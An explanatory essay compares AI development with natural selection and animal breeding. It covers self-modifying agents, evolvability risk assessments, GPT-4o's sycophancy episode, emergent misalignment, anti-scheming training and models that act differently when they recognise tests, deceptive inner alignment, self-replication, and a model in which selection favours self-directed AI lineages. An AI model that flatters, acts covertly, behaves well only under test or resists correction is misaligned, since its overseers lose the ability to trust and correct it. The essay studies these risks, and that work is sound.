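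Ray argued that this depended on the programs copying themselves. If the experimenter's software does the copying, the experimenter has to decide in advance what counts as success, and Ray thought such selection could "never be as creative as natural selection". He ran Tierra on a simulated computer, partly because he worried that programs that evolved in the machine code of real computers might be hard to eradicate.

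The Darwin Gödel Machine uses the method that Ray rejected. Its agents are programs that control how a language model uses tools and organises its work, and the language model never changes. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe how the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. The parent reviews its test records, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

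After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of problems on SWE-bench, a test made of real software bugs, compared with 20.0 percent for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Among other changes, the agents gained better tools for editing files and began to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. Progress slowed early when the original agent did all the rewriting, so the agents' improvements to themselves seem to have helped. The improvements also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that the system hadn't used. With it, the original agent scored 19.0 percent on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5 percent.

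The best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their own parents. In nature such a setback might have ended the line, but the archive kept every working agent, and any of them could reproduce at any time. More importantly, no agent could gain by exploiting its neighbours, as Tierra's parasites did, because an agent reproduced only if the system selected it. People wrote the selection rule and chose the tests, so Boudry is right to call this breeding.

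But people were no longer producing the variants, and later systems automate more of the process. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a successor called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This is close to Harris's mathematical result that a program's long-run success depends more on its descendants' fitness than on its own. Neither change by itself lets an agent control how many copies of it run.

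### Who controls copying now

Viruses can't copy themselves without a cell's machinery, yet they evolve very effectively. So natural selection could still act on AI models even though they need people to copy them. Unlike cells, however, people can refuse to copy a model.

The effect of one developer's refusal depends on how it released the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers decides how many copies run and when to retire them. Once it publishes the weights, anyone who has downloaded them can make more copies, and the company can't recall them. People may not follow its licence terms either. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include its terms, but Laufer and colleagues found that when derivatives of Gemma models changed licence, they most often listed one with no such conditions. Developers who publish weights give up control to many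 other people, and so far people, rather than the models themselves, have mostly kept it.

AI systems do a growing share of the work of building AI. They write code, produce training examples and grade other models' answers. In Tang and colleagues' study of inheritance, a language model wrote the documents that gave some of the teachers their preferences. A single percentage for AI's share could easily mislead, because a system might write nearly all of a company's code while people make every decision about what to release. That would mainly speed up the production of variants. Another system might write no code and only score the candidates, but if the company always releases the one with the highest score, that system is in effect the breeder, even if a person carries out the release.

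In the tests that Müller and colleagues cite, AI systems went further and copied themselves.

### Measuring evolvability

Rana and Singh want regulators to ask of an AI system not only how capable it is but also "Can this system become a lineage?" Their evolvability risk assessment looks for five properties:

- The system can replicate or start new instances of itself autonomously.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or other parts persist in a form that later versions inherit.
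- It has ways to vary, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging.
- Something selects among the variants, such as test scores, user engagement, market performance or success at evading controls.
- It can act on its surroundings, for instance through a browser, rented computers or a robot.

They think the need is becoming urgent because of systems such as Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run.

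The list would pick out the right kind of system, but it doesn't separate breeding from natural selection very well. The Darwin Gödel Machine creates new agents without waiting for a person, passes on and varies their code, and selects among the results. It has at least four of the five properties, although people control the whole process and keep it in an isolated environment. Rana and Singh address control through their conditions for release, which would forbid a system to acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. They would also require isolated running, independent logs of risky actions, shutdown tests, and variants with digital signatures that the developer can revoke. Revoking a signature would do little about published weights, because someone running a copy at home can ignore it.

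Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, merges and reward models. Documentation on Hugging Face is thinning, which suggests that few people will do this unless they have to. Methods like PhyloLM could help catch false records. Rana and Singh's list omits the model that produced the training data, but subliminal learning is a reason to record that too, even if the data are only numbers.

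Their assessment lists properties rather than giving a number, which is probably sensible. Godfrey-Smith's Darwinian spaces similarly give each property of an evolving population its own axis, so AI can be close to textbook natural selection in one respect and far from it in another.

| Dimension | Typical organisms | Today's AI models | Closeness to textbook natural selection |
|---|---|---|---|
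| Fidelity of copying | High, with a few errors | Perfect for files, approximate in distillation | Partial |
| Source of variation | Random mutation, and often sex | Mostly deliberate training, merging and editing | Far |
| Heredity | DNA from one or two parents | Weights from a parent, plus traits learned from other models' outputs | Fairly close |
| Pattern of descent | A tree in animals, partly a web in bacteria | A tree of fine-tuned models, with links from merging and distillation | Close to bacteria |
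| Effect of small changes | Usually small | Usually small for weights, often ruinous for ordinary code | Close for weights |
| Reproductive specialisation | Egg and sperm cells in animals, little in slime moulds | Saved weights found new models, and running copies rarely do | Partial |
| Role of the individual's own traits | Usually large | Mixed, since a maker's reach and prices also matter | Partial |
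| What decides success | Survival and reproduction in the environment | Developers, customers and the tests they choose | Far |
| Control of copying | The organism, or a host that cannot choose | People, outside a few tests | Far |

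## Does breeding for good behaviour produce it?

People still control nearly all copying of AI models, so writers who compare AI with domestic animals are mostly right that people do the selecting. These writers expect selection to produce docile AI, much as owners who kept gentle dogs produced gentle dogs. Animal breeders have about a century of theory and records relevant to this expectation. Selection usually changes the trait that the breeder measures, but it often changes other traits too, sometimes for the worse.

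### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the effect of one round of selection with a short formula:

$$R = h^2 S$$

The selection differential, $S$, is the difference between the chosen parents' average for a trait and the whole population's average. The heritability, $h^2$, is roughly the share of the trait's variation that parents pass on to their offspring. Multiplying the two gives the response, $R$, which is how far the next generation's average moves.

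Suppose a herd averages 50 on a 100-point scale of calmness, and the farmer breeds only from animals that average 70. The selection differential is 20. If the heritability is 0.35, the response is 7, and the calves will average 57. The parents' other 13 points came from things the calves don't inherit, such as a quiet upbringing or a good day at the test.

A developer who picks the best of several AI models faces a similar shortfall. A copy has exactly the same weights as the original, but a test score depends partly on which questions were asked. Suppose 100 versions of a model average 80 on an honesty test, and the best one scores 90. If only 30 percent of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between the versions, the best one should score about 83 on a fresh set of questions.

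Heritability is specific to a population and its environment, so the equation is most reliable one generation ahead. Selection also uses up the genetic differences it depends on. If all the animals had the same genes for calmness, its heritability would be zero, and breeding only from the calmest animals would make no progress.

### Selecting one trait moves others

A single gene often affects several traits, and genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to pass to offspring together. Selecting for one trait, X, can therefore change another trait, Y, that nobody selected. Breeders call this a correlated response:

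$$CR_Y = i\,h_X\,h_Y\,r_A\,\sigma_Y$$

Here $i$ is the selection differential for X, measured in standard deviations (a measure of a trait's spread). $h_X$ and $h_Y$ are the square roots of the two heritabilities, $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of Y, and $r_A$ is the genetic correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose $i$ is 1, both heritabilities are 0.25 and the genetic correlation is −0.6. Each generation, X rises by 0.25 standard deviations and Y falls by 0.15. After ten generations at this rate, Y would be down 1.5 standard deviations, and the average animal would rank in the lowest 7 percent of the original population for Y.

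*The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* reports that more than 20 years of selection greatly increased egg production in Dekalb XL, a commercial line of laying hens. Over the same period, deaths from pecking and cannibalism rose about tenfold among hens with untrimmed beaks. A hen in a shared cage may lay more eggs partly by bullying the others. According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, the most productive hens in a coop are also the nastiest, so a farmer who breeds from them can end up with fewer eggs in total.

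The geneticist William Muir solved the problem by measuring the performance of groups instead. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes how he housed each family of hens together in cages of nine and kept or rejected whole families according to how the group performed. Mortality fell from 68 percent in the second generation to 8.8 percent in the sixth, similar to that of unselected hens living alone, which had no cagemates to peck them.

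Breeders can't easily predict whether selecting for one trait will increase or decrease another. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* collects cases in which selecting poultry for body weight or efficient feeding reduced aggression, and others in which selecting pigs for lean growth favoured fearful, excitable animals. Müller and colleagues make a prediction of this kind when they warn that breeding AI for intelligence will make it harder to control, and evidence from livestock can't settle whether they are right.

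Muir's experiment with caged hens is more directly useful to AI developers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although these systems will soon interact with one another. Testing an agent alone can't show whether it would cheat other agents, just as caging a hen alone can't show whether it would peck other hens. The paper suggests testing agents alongside a varied set of other agents. Muir's results suggest also scoring the outcome for everyone in the test, so that an agent gains nothing by doing well at the others' expense. This would still leave people outside the test unprotected, since Muir measured only what happened inside the cage.

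### The Novosibirsk foxes

The best-known attempt to breed for good behaviour began in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started selecting silver foxes for tameness at Novosibirsk in Siberia. He wanted to know whether selecting for tameness alone would also produce the floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats that many domestic animals share. He began with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the first forty years of the experiment, during which the team bred about 45,000 foxes.

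An experimenter tested each fox pup monthly from the age of one month to six or seven months, offering it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The least tame foxes fled or bit, the middle class tolerated handling, and the tamest wagged their tails and whined. By the sixth generation the team needed a new category, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. In the later years the team typically bred no more than 4 or 5 percent of males and about 20 percent of females. The team did not train the foxes and allowed them only brief contact with people, so that any change in temperament would come from their genes.

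Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* gives the share of foxes classed as elite in the sixth generation, and Trut gives the shares for later generations.

| Generation | Elite foxes |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 30 to 35 | 70–80% |

This is strong evidence that breeding can change behaviour. Trut's team also moved newborns and embryos between tame and less tame mothers, and estimated that genes accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in how foxes reacted to an experimenter. Several foxes escaped from the farm, and all came back. But even after thirty generations of very strict selection, at least a fifth of the foxes were not in the top class for tameness.

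Other traits also changed. White patches appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and rolled tails, and after 15 to 20 generations some foxes had short legs or misaligned jaws. Most of these traits were rare, with frequencies ranging from a few foxes per hundred to a few per ten thousand. The fall in stress hormones was more widespread. After 12 generations, resting levels were little more than half those of a control group, and after 28 to 30 they had halved again. Belyaev thought selection for tameness altered genes that regulate hormones and early development, and that this caused the visible changes.

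Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, dispute that part of the story. They trace the foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the 1880s. A promoter named Leo Frank supplied 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. Photographs from the island show friendly foxes, and its farmers had bred for white markings. So most of the side traits existed decades before Belyaev began his selection.

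Even so, some of these traits were more common in his tame foxes. Lord and colleagues report white patches in 12 percent of the selected population and curled tails in 9 percent, compared with 1 percent for each trait in the unselected population. But they found no evidence that foxes with white patches were tamer than the others in the selected population. Both populations were also small enough for chance to cause large differences. Another change, the longer breeding season, may have followed directly from tameness, because chronic stress makes captive animals breed less.

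*Defining the Domestication Syndrome* replied that the critics' criteria were too restrictive, though it accepted some of their points about the foxes' origins. Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that the data were still insufficient. The dispute casts doubt on the popular story that ten generations turned a wild animal into a pet, but not on the change in temperament. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* says the foxes' rapid response strongly suggests that selection was acting on genetic variation the founders already had. When Belyaev tried wild river otters instead, few of them bred in captivity, and he gave up.

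The history of the foxes may help explain why developers can make a language model polite so quickly. A model that has learned to continue human writing can already write as a patient teacher or a swindler. Further training makes it far more likely to write as the teacher, which takes much less work than creating that character from nothing. But the model may still be able to write as the swindler. The Novosibirsk institute also succeeded in breeding a line of aggressive foxes.

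### Good behaviour in two environments

In 1952 the geneticist Douglas Falconer suggested treating one trait, measured in two environments, as two correlated traits. A cow's growth on rich pasture and on poor pasture depends on some shared genes and some different ones, so a farmer who selects for growth on rich pasture also changes growth on poor pasture. If the two traits vary equally and are equally heritable, the gain on poor pasture is the gain on rich pasture multiplied by the genetic correlation between them, $r_A$.

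A model's honesty in a developer's tests and its honesty when customers use it are two traits in the same sense. If the correlation between them is close to 1, a developer who improves the first improves the second almost as much. If it is 0.5, only half the improvement carries over to customers. If it is negative, the model becomes less honest with customers as its test scores improve. The developer sees only the test scores, both when training a model and when choosing among finished ones.

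This went wrong for OpenAI with an update to GPT-4o that it began releasing on 24 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people a week were using, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

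OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a new signal to the reward signals OpenAI combines to score a model's answers in training. The new signal was based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press. The update also improved the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

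A change of weighting can change which answer ranks higher. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9.

| Weight on main signal / users | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 50% / 50% | 6.5 | 7.5 |

Training pushes the model towards frankness under the first weighting and towards flattery under the second, even though the answers and their scores are the same.

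OpenAI then tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it measured how much the model pleased people, which was nearly what the new reward signal had rewarded in training. Only the expert testers, who supplied a different kind of evidence, noticed anything. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics look good, and that it is adding tests for flattery.

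Heylighen describes the general problem, known as Goodhart's law or Campbell's law. The more people use a number as a target, the less reliably it measures what they wanted. His examples are teachers who teach to the test and scientists who split one finding across several thin papers. Similarly, AI agents sometimes learn to manipulate the program that scores them instead of doing the task.

The flattery was obvious enough that users and OpenAI's own staff noticed it within days, and the company still had the old version and went back to it. In that respect, breeding worked as Boudry would expect, since a breeder who dislikes a result can return to earlier stock. A fault that pleased users while slowly harming them, or that harmed somebody else, would probably have lasted longer, especially if users had become attached to the model by then.

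### Narrow training with broad effects

Flattery is close to what the thumbs-up button rewards, but some correlated responses in AI are much stranger. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding exercises, unrelated to ethics or AI's place in the world, in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time to eight open questions on other subjects, chosen to bring out the effect. The original GPT-4o never did. The further-trained model said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested dangerous doses of medicine to a user who was bored. It gave misaligned answers about 6 percent of the time on a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

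In a control experiment, they trained another copy of GPT-4o on equally insecure code, but in these examples the user asked for it, explaining that it was for a computer security class. This model did not become broadly misaligned, even though a scorer who looked only at the code would have treated the two training sets as the same. A plausible explanation is that writing insecure code for someone who asked for it is consistent with being helpful, while slipping it to someone who didn't ask is what a malicious character would do. Training on the second kind of example would then make that whole character more likely.

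Later work supports this explanation. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips about extreme sports, with up to 40 percent of answers misaligned. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a pattern in the model's internal activity that was strongest on text from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour.

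Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, studied why the effect varies so much from one question to another. They found that narrow training shifted the model's internal activity in fairly similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions, much as a single gene can affect several traits. They also varied the training schedule, but found no strong example of a version that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. The model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training gave some indication of how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. So a developer, unlike a fox breeder in 1959, might be able to work out in advance where to look for side effects.

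Betley and colleagues' results show that a developer can't assume a small fault in the training data will have only small effects. If a model is rewarded for thousands of answers that cut corners in one kind of task, it may become somewhat less scrupulous in others. Betley and colleagues deliberately chose bad training data, so their results don't show that ordinary training produces malicious models.

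The same mechanism can help developers. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour by training the misaligned model on a few hundred correct examples. If good behaviour also spreads to situations the examples don't cover, developers don't have to anticipate everything. Something like this must already happen to a large extent, since models trained on a comparatively small set of answers respond politely to an enormous range of new questions.

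### What developers have measured

Developers have some evidence that deliberate training reduces even fairly sophisticated bad behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of covert actions such as hiding relevant information from the user or secretly breaking a rule. They trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against covert actions before acting, then tested them in a wide range of situations unlike those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in o3, and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in o4-mini.

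This is about a thirtyfold reduction in new situations, which is what a breeder would hope for. But the trained models' reasoning also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and they were less likely to act covertly in those cases. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognising tests. A model that can distinguish tests from real use can behave differently in each, so a developer has less reason to assume that Falconer's correlation between the two environments is close to 1.

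The size of that part is hard to estimate. If the trained model behaved as well in use as in the tests, it would take about 4,000 covert actions in a million similar tasks. If it confidently classified a tenth of those tasks as real use and returned to its old rate in them, it would take more than 16,000. That is still far below the 130,000 expected without the training, so the training would be well worth doing even in the second case.

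Newer models and methods may do better, but models have also become more capable, and an agent can do more damage than a chatbot with the same failure rate. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's models.

### The argument from contraception

People who expect breeding to fail badly often point to human evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, natural selection favoured whatever left more copies of genes, yet hardly anyone wants to maximise copies of their genes. People want food, sex, love and status. In the environments where those wants evolved, satisfying them led to children, but once people had contraceptives, many chose to have sex without having children.

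Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, turned this into a general warning about machine learning. They distinguish the goal that a training process selects for from any goal that the trained system pursues. The system's own goal may be only a stand-in that led to good scores during training. Stand-ins have an advantage because they are easier to use. A baby that dislikes pain can learn from a stubbed toe at once. If it cared only about its genes, it would have to work out how the injury affects its number of descendants. Heylighen's vicarious selectors are also stand-ins.

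Hubinger and colleagues called the task of making a system's own goal match the goal it is trained for "inner alignment". Their most worrying case is a system that understands its training, has a different goal, and behaves well so that developers won't change it. Selection would favour such a system as much as an honest one, because their scores would be the same.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) go further and argue that knowing what trainers rewarded doesn't let people predict what a trained mind will end up wanting. Someone watching early humans seek out sugar for its energy would not have predicted that their descendants would make sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to have similarly odd preferences about the world, few of which would leave room for people.

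One real case is enough to show that long, relentless selection can produce a capable creature that doesn't care about what it was selected for. It can't show how often this happens, and the case for the stronger conclusion depends almost entirely on how closely AI training resembles evolution.

### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks evolution is a poor comparison for AI training. He argues in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) that natural selection acted on genomes, not directly on what people want. Genomes set up a brain with some built-in rewards and a way of learning, and each brain then learned its values from experience. The human genome holds about six billion bits and the brain has about 100 trillion connections, or some 16,000 for every bit, so genes can't specify a person's values connection by connection. Nearly everything a brain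 has learned is lost at death, except what it has passed on through culture.

Training an AI model is much more direct than evolution, because developers adjust the weights that produce its behaviour. The equivalent of evolution would be a developer who never adjusted the weights and only changed the training program, keeping the versions whose models did well. Pope therefore thinks a person's learning during their lifetime is a better comparison for AI training than evolution is.

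Pope makes a similar point about ice cream in another essay from 2023, a long reply to an interview with Yudkowsky. People in the distant past had no desire for ice cream because they had never eaten any. Modern people eat it, enjoy it and learn to want more. In machine learning terms, they are rewarded for eating ice cream, so it is unsurprising that they come to like it. Pope advises developers not to reward AI systems for doing bad things.

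The evidence from language models mostly fits his account. OpenAI's model became agreeable after the company rewarded agreeable answers, and a model that Betley and colleagues trained on sly behaviour became slyer. Both results were recognisably related to the training, unlike the arbitrary preferences that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Developers could also correct both problems by training the model further or restoring an earlier version, whereas natural selection has had only a few generations to respond to modern contraceptives.

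But the same cases show how hard Pope's advice is to follow. OpenAI didn't intend to reward flattery. Developers have to recognise a bad action before they can refuse to reward it, and recognising one gets harder as models do work that developers can't fully check.

Pope's own comparison isn't wholly reassuring, either. Parents who punish a child for lying may get an honest child, or one who lies more carefully. A pupil whose school pays for every book read may come to love books, or may care only about the money and choose short ones. Training by reward fixes what the learner does in the situations where the rewards occurred, but different motives can produce the same behaviour there. Most children do turn out reasonably decent, but they start with a human capacity for affection and shame. A language model starts with human writing, and nobody knows how well that substitutes for this capacity.

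The foxes fit between the two comparisons. Belyaev's team worked as evolution does, by selecting genomes and then leaving each fox to grow up in its cage. Trut thought the foxes would show their full potential only if people also raised them like puppies. AI developers put most of their effort into training, the counterpart of raising, which gives them far more control over a model than a breeder has over any one animal. They also select which training methods and finished models to keep.

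### Eight billion successes

Another objection, which Jacob Cannell makes in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), is that evolution did rather well with humans by its own standard, the spread of genes. Before farming there were perhaps a few million people, and now there are more than eight billion. It is hard to think of a large animal that has done better. Contraception has slowed the growth, but most people still want children and have them. On this view, the desires that imperfectly stand in for a goal of reproducing have worked well enough, even through enormous changes in how people live.

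This is a fair correction to the way many people present the contraception argument. They tend to compare humans with an imaginary creature that only maximises its descendants, and to treat any difference as complete failure. A developer might be quite satisfied with an AI that served people's interests as well as humans have spread their genes so far.

Critics reply that the success is recent and may not last. South Korean women were having about 0.75 children each in 2024, well below the 2.1 or so needed to keep a population steady. At that rate, 100 people would have about 36 children and fewer than five great-grandchildren. Few countries have birth rates that low, and selection may eventually favour people with a stronger desire for children. Even so, South Korea's birth rate shows that the link between what people want and what spreads their genes can weaken quickly when conditions change.

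They also point out that people care little about passing on their genes when doing so doesn't get them what they want. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would be eager to donate to a sperm bank, but most men never consider it. If people could live for thousands of years as software with no genes, some would gladly accept. Humans became numerous because the things they wanted usually led to children, and they would forgo having children if they found a better way to get those things.

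The two sides partly answer different questions. Cannell asks whether the selected creature has done well by the criterion so far, and his critics ask whether it would still do well if it had much more power. Cannell's question is more useful for AI systems that people can still correct, since a tolerable stand-in for the intended goal can be improved when it starts to fail. The critics' question matters more for a system that could refuse correction, because the mismatch between human behaviour and reproductive success might also have been fixed if contraceptives could have been removed.

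### What a breeder can promise

A breeder who measures a heritable trait and keeps selecting for it can be fairly confident that its average will shift in the chosen direction, at least under test conditions. This is very useful. The foxes bred for tameness were tame, and a model that acts covertly in 0.4 percent of tests is safer to use than one that does so in 13 percent, other things being equal.

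The breeder's equation also implies that progress stops once every candidate gets full marks on the safety test. The chosen models then score no higher than the rest, so the selection differential is zero and so is the response, however many faults remain. Further progress requires a harder or different test, and somebody has to think of a fault before they can write a test for it. Looking inside models may help, since it can reveal differences between candidates that behave alike.

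Selection for safety also competes with selection for everything else developers want. Müller and colleagues think a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes breeding AI more dangerous. In the simplest case, a farmer who gives equal weight to two unrelated traits makes 71 percent as much progress on each as selecting for that trait alone would achieve. If the traits have a correlation of −0.5, the figure falls to 50 percent. Nobody has measured the correlation between usefulness and safety in AI, and it may differ from one kind of safety to another. Customers want an assistant that follows instructions, so usefulness and obedience may well improve together, but they have less reason to pay for an agent that keeps stopping to ask permission.

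## Does dependence keep partners cooperative?

Breeding keeps an AI model well behaved only while people go on choosing which models to copy. Those who hope for a partnership want a safeguard that would outlast this control. They argue that if AI needs humans, it has its own reason to treat them well, as Butler claimed about machines in 1863. But some organisms that can't reproduce without a partner harm that partner anyway.

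### A virus and a soybean

*Selection of Benevolence in a Host-Parasite System* (Bull, Molineux and Rice, 1991) describes an experiment with a virus that infects the gut bacterium *E. coli* without killing it. An infected cell grows more slowly and releases new viruses, and when it divides, its daughters carry the infection. The virus can spread vertically, through its host's offspring, or horizontally, to unrelated cells. When the researchers allowed only vertical transmission, variants that did little harm took over. When they let the virus infect new cells as well, harsher variants did better.

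To see why, suppose a cell with a mild virus leaves 1.9 infected daughters per round and infects 0.1 new cells, while a cell with a harsh virus leaves 1.5 infected daughters and infects 1.0 new cells. With both routes open, the harsh virus produces 2.5 infected cells per round and the mild one 2.0, so the ratio of harsh to mild grows about ninefold in ten rounds. If researchers block new infections, the totals fall to 1.5 for the harsh virus and 1.9 for the mild one, and the ratio of mild to harsh grows about elevenfold in ten rounds.

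The virus depended completely on bacteria in both treatments, so dependence can't explain the difference. The difference came from whether a virus lost anything by harming the particular cell it lived in. AI models spread among unrelated people and firms, so a model that harms one user loses little if it gains two others. Rainey imagines a law that would give children copies of their parents' AI, which would create a vertical route of transmission, but no country has such a law.

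Even a real mutualism may harm others. *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, which describes later work with a similar virus, lists several viruses that help their hosts. One lets panic grass survive in the hot soils of Yellowstone. Another lets cholera bacteria infect the human gut, which benefits the virus and the bacteria but harms the person. An AI system and its user could similarly benefit each other at a third party's expense.

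Partners that spread horizontally can still cooperate if the host punishes cheats. Soybeans take up soil bacteria called rhizobia and house them in root nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen gas into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them. Fixing nitrogen takes a lot of energy, and several strains may share one plant, so a strain that stopped fixing it could live off the others' work.

In *Host sanctions and the legume-rhizobium mutualism* (2003), Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues stopped a normally cooperative strain of rhizobia from fixing nitrogen by replacing the air with a mixture of argon and oxygen. Whether they did this to whole plants, half of a root system or single nodules, the bacteria's reproductive success fell by about half. The plant may cause this drop by cutting the oxygen supply to nodules that aren't fixing nitrogen. Halving reproduction is enough to keep strains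 that cheat by not fixing nitrogen from spreading, unless cheating would otherwise more than double their reproduction.

Kiers (2006) then let rhizobia fix about 1, 17, 33, 50 or 100 percent of the nitrogen they could. The more they fixed, the better they reproduced, so the plant seems to penalize rhizobia more the less they fix. Penalties also became harsher when the plants received nitrate, which gave them another source of nitrogen. Plants seem able to penalize their partners more harshly when they need them less.

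Biologists still disagree about some of the ways legumes keep rhizobia cooperative. The review *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* calls it "less clear" whether legumes actively punish poor nodules than whether they favour good strains when nodules form. *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* (2026) finds that peas penalise whole nodules rather than single cells, so a strain that fixes little nitrogen may escape punishment if it shares a nodule with a productive one. Customers have a similar problem when a company sells its good and bad AI models in one subscription, because they can't stop paying for the bad models without losing the good ones.

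### Helpfulness as insurance

People can't easily tie AI's fate to their own, but they can favour the systems that help them, as soybeans favour productive nodules. Lo and Zhao model when this would be enough to keep AI cooperative. In their model, an AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting from three months to a year. Each instance (a fixed amount of computing power running part of a lineage) either puts all its resources into replication, which is the self-directed action, or takes the aligned action and spends some of them on a service to humans, such as maintaining infrastructure, and so makes fewer copies of itself. The aligned share, $f$, is the proportion of a lineage's instances that take the aligned action, and later generations inherit it.

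Every so often, a shared failure hits the whole lineage at once, because its instances use the same weights and infrastructure. Instances then reach the next generation only if humans restore them or the lineage restores itself. Humans try to restore the ones that have helped them, with some mistakes. The aligned share that grows fastest in the long run, and which natural selection therefore favours, is

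$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\frac{1-s}{r} - (1-p)\frac{h_A/h_H}{r}$$

The share is 0 if the formula gives a negative number and 1 if it gives more than 1. The formula applies when humans only repair AI after failures and give it nothing extra in normal times.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Probability of a shared failure in each AI generation | 0.02 |
| $c$ | Fraction of its normal replication that an aligned instance gives up | 0.1 |
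| $s$ | Targeting accuracy: the probability that humans restore an aligned instance (they restore a self-directed one with probability $1-s$) | 0.9 |
| $r$ | $2s-1$, the difference between those two probabilities | 0.8 |
| $h_H$ | Human restoration capacity: copies that a restored instance gains after a failure | Only the ratio $h_A/h_H$ matters |
| $h_A$ | Copies that each instance gets after a failure from the lineage's own repairs | 0 |

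The first term is the value of alignment as insurance. It is easiest to derive when humans target perfectly and the lineage can't restore itself. In that case, only the aligned share $f$ survives a failure. Growth in normal generations is proportional to $1-cf$. Since growth multiplies over the generations, the lineage does best when $p\log f + (1-p)\log(1-cf)$ is largest. Setting the slope to zero gives $f = p/c$, or 0.2 with the values in the table.

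We can check this by following lineages that start at the same size through 100 generations, two of which bring a failure.

| Aligned share | Final size, as a percentage of the largest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 68 |
| 0.2 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 30 |
| 1 | 0.6 |

The fully self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first failure, which wipes it out. The fully aligned lineage survives both failures unharmed but gives up a tenth of its growth in each of the other 98 generations. A mixed lineage does better than either, just as a farmer in a dry region may do better by planting some of a low-yielding crop that survives drought.

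The second term of the formula lowers the favoured share to account for human mistakes. If humans restore a self-directed instance 10 percent of the time, it gets some of the insurance without being aligned, and the favoured share falls from 0.2 to about 0.08. If targeting accuracy drops below about 86 percent, natural selection favours no alignment. The third term lowers the share further to account for self-restoration. At 90 percent accuracy, selection favours no alignment once a lineage's own restoration capacity exceeds about 6 percent of the human capacity. With perfect targeting, that threshold rises to about 20 percent.

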